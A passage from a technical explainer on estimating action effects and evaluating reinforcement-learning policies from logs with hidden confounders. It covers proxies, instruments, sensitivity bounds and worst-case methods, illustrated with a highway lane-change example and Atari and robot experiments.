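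A drone log may already contain candidate proxies. A lead driver approaching a truck is more likely to signal, so the distance to the truck could serve as W. Another car further back may slow when its driver sees the light, and that slowing could serve as V. But followers can see the truck too, and if they slow for it before any light comes on, W is related to the action by a route other than the signal. According to *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024), the validity of each proxy also depends on the other, so an engineer has to judge them as a pair.

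Miao and colleagues show that one suitable camera is enough to test whether the action has any effect, provided the action has more possible values than the hidden cause. Suppose followers can brake, coast or hold their speed, and the light is on or off. Each action gives one point on a graph of the lane-change rate against the camera's "on" rate. If the action makes no difference, both rates depend only on how often the light was on, so the three points lie on a straight line. A clear departure from the line is evidence of an effect. With only two actions, the test can't detect an effect, because a line passes through any two points.

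### From one decision to many

In reinforcement learning, the hidden cause can affect the reward and the next state at every step. Several methods use observations from the sequence as proxies for this cause, with earlier observations as action proxies and current ones as outcome proxies. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Bennett and Kallus used previous and current clinical observations in this way in 2023. Their estimator ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where naive estimators failed.

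Later work extends these methods to more problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) covers actions such as how hard to brake, and both evaluates given policies and searches for the best one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) considers a demonstrator who could see a context that the log omits, and uses proxies to work out the reward a new policy would earn without seeing that context. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate bridge functions for both the reward and the next observation, which an agent can use to plan. The earlier two-stage method split the data once and used one part for each stage. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos rotate the parts between stages, which wastes less data.

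A simpler approach is to adjust for a noisy proxy directly. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report 65% higher reward from a method of this type on invented dosing, pricing and advertising tasks. In the highway model, adjusting directly for a 90% accurate camera still left 32 points of bias, so a higher reward doesn't mean the estimated effects are right.

### Combining logs from different places

An engineer may have logs from two cities, neither of which matches the city where the car will drive. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues combined instruments and proxies with rules for transferring causal knowledge between settings. Suppose drivers in the first city respond to slowing and wet roads just as they do in the target city, but it rains less there. The second city has the target's weather but different driving habits. Let W be the wetness of the road, which slowing doesn't affect. The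 method solves

$$E_1[\,h(W,A,S)-Y\mid Z_1,Z_2\,]=0,\qquad g(a,s)=E_2[\,h(W,a,s)\mid S=s\,].$$

The subscripts on E refer to the two cities. The first equation finds how the action and the wetness affect the outcome in the first city, using an instrument for each. The second averages the result over the second city's weather. The function g is then the average outcome of each action in that city.

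If the action affects W, as slowing affects the gap, the distribution of W is also confounded, and another bridge equation with proxies corrects it. Liao and colleagues then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over all the effects that fit the data reasonably well, which makes the policy less likely to take actions with little evidence behind them.

They tested the method on invented models with known effects, removing one component at a time. The table gives the average error in the estimated effects for a single decision, and the reward lost relative to the best policy in a five-step task. The first row is for the largest samples (16,000 records and 32,000 sequences per log). The other rows give the values at which the incomplete methods settled.

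| Method | Error in effects, one decision | Reward lost, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Without instruments | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| First log only | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Second log only | 0.37 | Not reported |
| Naive regression on pooled logs | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The full method kept improving with more data while the others levelled off, but it needs that data to do well. With 250 records per log, its error was about 1.7, several times the error at which any of the incomplete methods levelled off. With 1,000 sequences, it lost 0.119 of reward, more than the eventual loss from leaving out the instruments. Weaker instruments also led to worse policies.

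Liao and colleagues built the instruments in these tests to be valid. A driving log would need one source of variation in slowing and another in the wetness of the road, both unrelated to any hidden cause of the outcome. A random prompt to slow down could supply the first. The timetable of a street-washing lorry may not be valid as the second, because drivers also react to the lorry.

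## Bounding the effect when it cannot be recovered

If a log contains no usable proxy or instrument, an analyst can't calculate the effect of an action exactly, but can still use the log to rule out some values. The analyst can then ask how wide the remaining range is and which extra assumptions would narrow it.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often lead cars would change lane if no follower ever slowed. In the noisy highway model, followers keep going in 66% of encounters, and the log shows what happened in those. They account for lane changes in 5.55% of all encounters. In the other 34% the follower slowed, and nobody knows what the lead driver would have done otherwise. Perhaps none of those lead drivers would have changed lane, or perhaps all of them would. The rate must therefore lie between 5.55% and 39.55%. In general,

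$$P(a,y)\;\le\;P(y\mid do(a))\;\le\;P(a,y)+1-P(a).$$

| | Rate in the log | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follower slows | 8.4% | 5.6% | 39.6% | 27.5% |
| Every follower slows | 64.6% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 27.5% |

Subtracting one range from the other gives an effect of slowing between −17.6 and +82.4 percentage points. With two actions, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the log alone can never show whether the action helps or hurts. Without the log, the range would be twice as wide, from −100 to +100.

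The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) calls them too conservative to show which of two actions is better. They can still be useful for judging a single action. For example, if followers never slowed, lead cars on this highway would change lane in at most 39.6% of encounters, regardless of what the drone failed to record.

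### Limiting the influence on the action

The ends of these ranges require an extreme hidden cause. The rate could reach 39.6% only if every follower who slowed was facing a lead driver who would otherwise have pulled out. An analyst who finds that implausible can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause influences the action.

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, sets this limit in terms of odds, the probability of taking the action divided by the probability of not taking it. For some number Γ of at least 1, it assumes that

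$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{P(a\mid s,u)\,/\,[1-P(a\mid s,u)]}{P(a\mid s)\,/\,[1-P(a\mid s)]}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence on the action. If Γ is 2, knowing its value can at most double or halve the odds of the action.

To turn this into bounds on the effect, recall that the log weights hidden conditions by P(u | a) when it should weight them by P(u). By Bayes' rule, multiplying P(u | a) by w(u) = P(a)/P(a | u) corrects the weights. The analyst doesn't know w, but the model keeps it between

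$$P(a)+\frac{1-P(a)}{\Gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(a)+\Gamma\,[1-P(a)],$$

and the weights must average 1 over the entries with action a. The highest possible lane-change rate comes from giving the entries with lane changes as much weight as these rules allow, and the lowest from giving them as little. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, solves this as a small linear program. With Γ = 2, the weights for followers who kept going lie between 0.83 and 1.34, so the logged rate of 8.4% could really be anything from 7.0% to 11.3%.

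| Γ | Lane changes if no follower slows | Lane changes if every follower slows | Effect of slowing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 64.6% | +56 |
| 2 | 7.0% to 11.3% | 43.3% to 76.3% | +32 to +69 |
| 2.5 | 6.7% to 12.7% | 39.0% to 78.6% | +26 to +72 |
| 5 | 6.1% to 19.8% | 30.5% to 83.3% | +11 to +77 |
| 10 | 5.8% to 34.1% | 26.2% to 85.6% | −8 to +80 |
| 17.5 | 5.7% to 37.8% | 24.4% to 86.6% | −13 to +81 |
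| No limit | 5.6% to 39.6% | 22.0% to 88.0% | −18 to +82 |

Accounting for the indicator light requires a Γ of about 17.5. Followers slow in 34% of encounters overall (odds of 0.515) and in 90% of encounters when the light is on (odds of 9, or 17.5 times as high). An analyst who thought a Γ of 2.5 was generous would conclude that slowing raises the lane-change rate by at least 26 percentage points, when it actually has no effect.

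The range first includes zero when Γ reaches 7.7, well below 17.5, because Γ limits only the hidden cause's link with the action, and the bounds allow its link with the outcome to be as strong as possible. A hidden cause that completely determined whether the lead car changed lane could produce this log with a Γ of 7.7. The light does not completely determine lane changes, so it needs a stronger link with slowing to produce the same association.

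### How to choose Γ

Published studies mostly use values far below the value for the light. Bruns-Smith tests values from 1.1, described as "barely confounded", to 10, "highly confounded". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an analysis of sepsis records in which values between 1.4 and 2.5 were enough to shift the recommended treatment from fluids towards vasopressors.

Some studies, including one by Namkoong and colleagues, use a scale that compares the odds under any two hidden conditions with each other, instead of comparing each with the average. On this scale the light's value is 81, because the odds of slowing are 9 with the light on and 1/9 with it off. Namkoong and colleagues use values of 2 and 5 in their simulations.

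The light's value on Tan's scale depends heavily on how followers behave. It would drop from 17.5 to 3.5 if they slowed for only half of the lit indicators. If they always slowed for a lit indicator and never otherwise, no finite value would be large enough. Drivers often react to one conspicuous signal, while a medical decision usually draws on many measurements, so there is little reason to borrow a value from medicine.

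Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking people who make such decisions, for example doctors. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, compare the hidden cause with recorded variables. They argue that in a study of lung cancer prevention, an unrecorded variable is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. An analyst could remove smoking from the data, see how much the odds of treatment change, and use that change as an upper bound on the hidden cause's effect on those odds.

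This argument is much weaker for drone footage. It works when the log contains the main reasons for the action, and highD lacks the most important one in the indicator example. Filming a few hundred encounters from the roadside would give a direct estimate of the light's Γ but would not account for a horn or a roadworks sign.

Analysts can report how large Γ would have to be to overturn their conclusion, instead of choosing a value for it. Namkoong and colleagues call this the design sensitivity, and it differs between claims drawn from the same log. On the highway, the claim that slowing encourages lane changes holds up to a Γ of 7.7. The claim that lead cars would change lane in fewer than 10% of encounters if followers never slowed fails at about 1.6. An engineer would need this second claim to let an automated car keep its speed.

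Knowledge about the outcome can also narrow the range. Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter that limits how much the hidden cause can change the odds of each possible next state. In a simulated grid task, limiting Γ alone could no longer guarantee that a new policy beat the old one once Γ reached 3. Adding the assumption that the hidden cause could at most double or halve the odds of each next state guaranteed the improvement for every Γ tested, up to 10.

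### Errors that feed into later steps

Engineers judge a policy that makes a series of decisions by estimating the value of each state, which is the total reward the policy would collect from there on. They usually work backwards, adding the immediate reward to the average value of the next state. A hidden common cause can bias both the estimated reward and the estimated chance of reaching each next state. Ruan and colleagues bound both with the same formula as above. If the demonstrator took action a in 66% of visits to a state, the log has no data on what would have happened if it had taken that action in the other 34%.

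*Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (Kausik, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows how these errors grow with the number of steps, H. In its analysis, the hidden cause affects the next state but not the reward, and Γ is 1 + ε for a small ε. Even with unlimited data, the next-state probabilities estimated from the log can then be off by an amount proportional to ε at each step. Ending up in a worse state can lose all the remaining reward, which is at most H. Over H steps, this gives the standard backward method an error at most proportional to εH².

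Kausik and colleagues also construct two environments that produce the same log, but the value of a new policy differs between them by 2εH. No method can distinguish the two from the log alone, so any method will have some unavoidable error that grows with the number of steps. These results assume that the hidden cause is drawn afresh at each step.

### Fresh or lasting hidden causes

Hidden causes that last can bias estimates far more than temporary ones. Bruns-Smith contrasts a patient's socio-economic status, which will probably be the same at the next hospital visit, with an earthquake in an oil field, which may affect one quarter's oil price but provide no information about the next quarter.

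Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a single hidden coin toss. The outcome is good if the coin lands heads, whatever anyone does. The demonstrator takes action 1 slightly more often after heads (58.6% of the time) than after tails (41.4%), which is a Γ of 2 on their scale. Always taking action 1 would give a good outcome half the time. The middle column of the table shows how often the outcome was good among logged sequences in which the demonstrator took action 1 every time.

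| Number of decisions | One coin for the whole sequence | A new coin for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 58.6% |

In the last column, the demonstrator sees a new coin before each decision, and the score is the share of coins that land heads. Each action is evidence about only one coin, so the average score is 8.6 points too high for a sequence of any length. With a single coin, every repetition of action 1 is further evidence of heads, so weak confounding at each step adds up to an almost total error.

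Namkoong and colleagues therefore focus on cases where the hidden cause affects only one decision. Their example is whether to give a patient antibiotics on arrival at intensive care. Undiagnosed heart failure might delay that decision, but they assume that staff afterwards follow protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation where the true Γ was 5, their method could show that giving antibiotics was better for assumed values of Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome by Γ, could no longer show this at 1.75.

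If a hidden cause persists, confounding in a single decision can make the bound too loose to use. Bruns-Smith compared this method with one that assumes a new hidden cause at each step, on a 20-step task where only the first decision was confounded. The demonstrator's policy scored −18.2, and the new policy would have scored −15.7 without confounding. The method that assumes new causes guaranteed the new policy a score of at least −16.0, still better than the demonstrator's. The method without that assumption guaranteed only −64.5, which is too low to show which policy is better. The methods measure Γ differently, but this lower bound was still unusable on this task when both were given the same value.

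Researchers have disagreed about which hidden causes the easier methods cover. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, computed bounds for tasks that never end, assuming that hidden causes are "memoryless". They wrote that this assumption covers a fixed trait of each individual, such as socio-economic status. Bruns-Smith treats fixed traits as the difficult case. That seems right, because Kallus and Zhou formally require that switching policies change the frequency of a recorded state by the same factor for every value of the hidden cause. If a trait affects how patients respond to treatment, a new policy will usually change those frequencies differently for patients with different traits. Bruns-Smith and Zhou's later paper excludes such fixed traits.

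That paper also offers a partial test. If the recorded future depends on the past only through the present state and action, then, under some technical conditions, any hidden cause of the actions is memoryless. Passing the test doesn't rule out a hidden cause. If the log fails the test, adding a few earlier states to the present one may help. Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their method when the log fails the test and the main worry is a fixed trait. They recommend collecting better measurements or using a model that includes the hidden state.

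A frame-by-frame driving log would probably fail. An indicator that flashes for four seconds spans 100 frames of highD, so the follower's braking a second ago contains information about the light that may be missing from the cars' current positions. An engineer could avoid much of this problem by treating the whole encounter as one decision.

A long sequence can reveal a hidden cause that lasts throughout it. Kausik and colleagues consider a hidden variable that is fixed for each sequence and shapes how the recorded states follow one another. By grouping sequences that unfold alike, they can estimate a policy's value correctly given enough data. But when the hidden cause can change within a sequence and its present value depends on its past values, the standard backward method can be badly wrong, even if the demonstrator's actions did not depend on the cause. Randomising the actions would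 not fix this error, because it comes from treating the recorded state as complete.

### Learning from the worst case

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) builds the bounds into the training of a game-playing agent. In the video game Pong, the demonstrator sees the whole screen and can aim where the opponent won't reach the ball, but the learner can't see the opponent or the score. The demonstrator tends to play towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the data than they are.

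Li and colleagues start from the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the value Q(s,a) of taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. They replace its usual update with a lower bound:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=P(a\mid s)\Bigl(E[Y\mid s,a]+\lambda\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Bigr)+\bigl[1-P(a\mid s)\bigr]\Bigl(y_{\min}+\lambda\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Bigr).$$

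Here Y is the immediate reward, y_min is the lowest possible reward, and λ discounts later rewards. The first part is the ordinary update, weighted by how often the demonstrator took action a in that state. The second part covers the times when the demonstrator did something else, and assumes that action a would then have earned the lowest reward and led to the worst state. In training, each recorded move updates the estimated value of every action, using the ordinary target for the action taken and the worst-case target for the rest. The program finds the worst state by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

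For a single decision with outcomes scored 0 or 1, this rule chooses the action with the most recorded successes rather than the highest success rate. An action that always worked but that the demonstrator took only 10% of the time gets a guaranteed value of 10%. The rule therefore favours actions the demonstrator took often. This helps in Pong if centre shots are rare and nearly always win, because the rule doesn't choose them for their high success rate alone.

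Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden. The table shows average scores for five of them. The last row is scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN trained on demonstrations | DQN trained by playing | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
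| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 288.8 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 281.6 | 237.2 | 980.0 |
| Average of all 12, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

The method beat the demonstrator in seven games. In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher, and the demonstrator tracks the gopher's movements underground. The learner can't see the tunnels, so it waits near the centre and moves when the gopher starts to break through, which works better than tracking it.

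Handling hidden causes probably accounts for less of the improvement than these scores suggest. In six of the games, including Breakout and Seaquest, the mask hides little more than the score and the remaining lives, which should hardly affect what a good move achieves, yet the ordinary DQN failed there too. This is probably because a skilled demonstrator rarely makes bad moves, so the DQN has little evidence that they are bad and may overrate them. The worst-case update lowers the estimated value of rare moves, which would fix that problem even without a hidden cause. Li and colleagues didn't compare the update with plain imitation or with a method designed only to avoid rare actions.

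In the tests, the program also kept requesting new moves from the demonstrator during training instead of using a fixed log. The detailed version of the algorithm sometimes takes a random action, which provides a little randomised data. Li and colleagues chose masks that left a good strategy available.

With a second, stronger demonstrator, the average rescaled score was 0.55. That demonstrator fought in the hidden half of the ring and scored 100, while the learner scored −16.9. With the other half hidden instead, the learner scored 100.

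### Using the best case to guide practice

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* extends the approach to simulated robots, whose joints can apply any force within a range. It computes an upper bound on each state's value, φ(s), instead of a lower one, by assuming that an action the demonstrator didn't take would have earned the highest reward and led to the best state. The robot then practises in the simulator, and for each move from s to s′ it receives a bonus of λφ(s′) − φ(s) on top of its ordinary reward.

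Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so they can speed up or slow down learning but can't change which policy is best. This matters because the neural version of the method uses several approximations, such as searching only nearby states for the best one, so φ is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

The experiments covered 18 tasks, each with one or more sensor readings removed from one of six simulated robots. A one-legged hopper that couldn't sense its thigh angle scored 1,450 with ordinary training and 2,762 with the bonuses, compared with about 3,300 for a hopper with all its sensors. The method had the highest average score in eight tasks. A robot with a memory network had the highest in five, including all three with a two-legged runner. In one of those three, it scored 7,957 against 2,055. None of the methods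 did well when the hopper couldn't sense the angles of its torso and all its joints.

This is a safer use of confounded data than learning a policy from the log alone, because the robot can discover through practice that a promising state is worse than it looked. An automated car could practise like this in a simulator, but only if the simulator reproduced how real drivers respond to indicators.

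### Is the worst case too cautious?

Worst-case methods may be too pessimistic to be useful. When a hidden cause can affect every decision, the bounds become uninformative after a few steps, according to the survey of economics applications. The worst case can also be absurd. The Atari method assumes that every move the demonstrator did not choose would have led to the worst position in the game.

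Defenders of bounds can reply that a narrower answer would need information from outside the log. Kallus and Zhou prove that every value between their bounds is possible given the data and their assumptions, so an analyst who reports a single number from the middle has added an assumption, perhaps without noticing.

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines rarely logged treatments rather than hidden causes, but the reasoning is similar. ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from hospital records, assumes that a rarely used treatment works as well as the average of the common ones. On that assumption, choosing treatments at random scores 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. If rare treatments always led to death, random choice would score 0.008. Nobody can tell from the records which figure is closer to the truth.

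Without any assumption about the rare treatments, Alif and colleagues could rank only 6.6% of the pairs of policies in which at least one used them. They couldn't even show that the clinicians did better than random choice, which supports the complaint that such bounds are too pessimistic. Assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit raised the share to 46.3%, but allowing a hidden benefit of a tenth of the largest possible cut it to 24.9%. On a simulator with known dynamics, none of the 152,237 rankings they certified was wrong. About one in ten was wrong when they had to estimate the dynamics of the common treatments from data.

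The reply justifies reporting the whole range, but it doesn't show that an agent should act as if the worst case were true, because the log doesn't determine how to choose under uncertainty. da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a common compromise of adopting a new policy only if its guaranteed value exceeds a threshold. That works well when there is a safe default. If nobody is close behind an automated car, it can slow gently with little downside, so a possible lane-change rate of 39.6% is a good reason not to keep its speed. If a lorry is close behind, slowing has its own risks, so neither action is a safe default.

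A wide range can also be a reason to collect different data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends. On the model highway, the assumption-free range for the effect of slowing stays 100 points wide however long the drone films. A few hundred encounters with randomised slowing would give a much narrower range.
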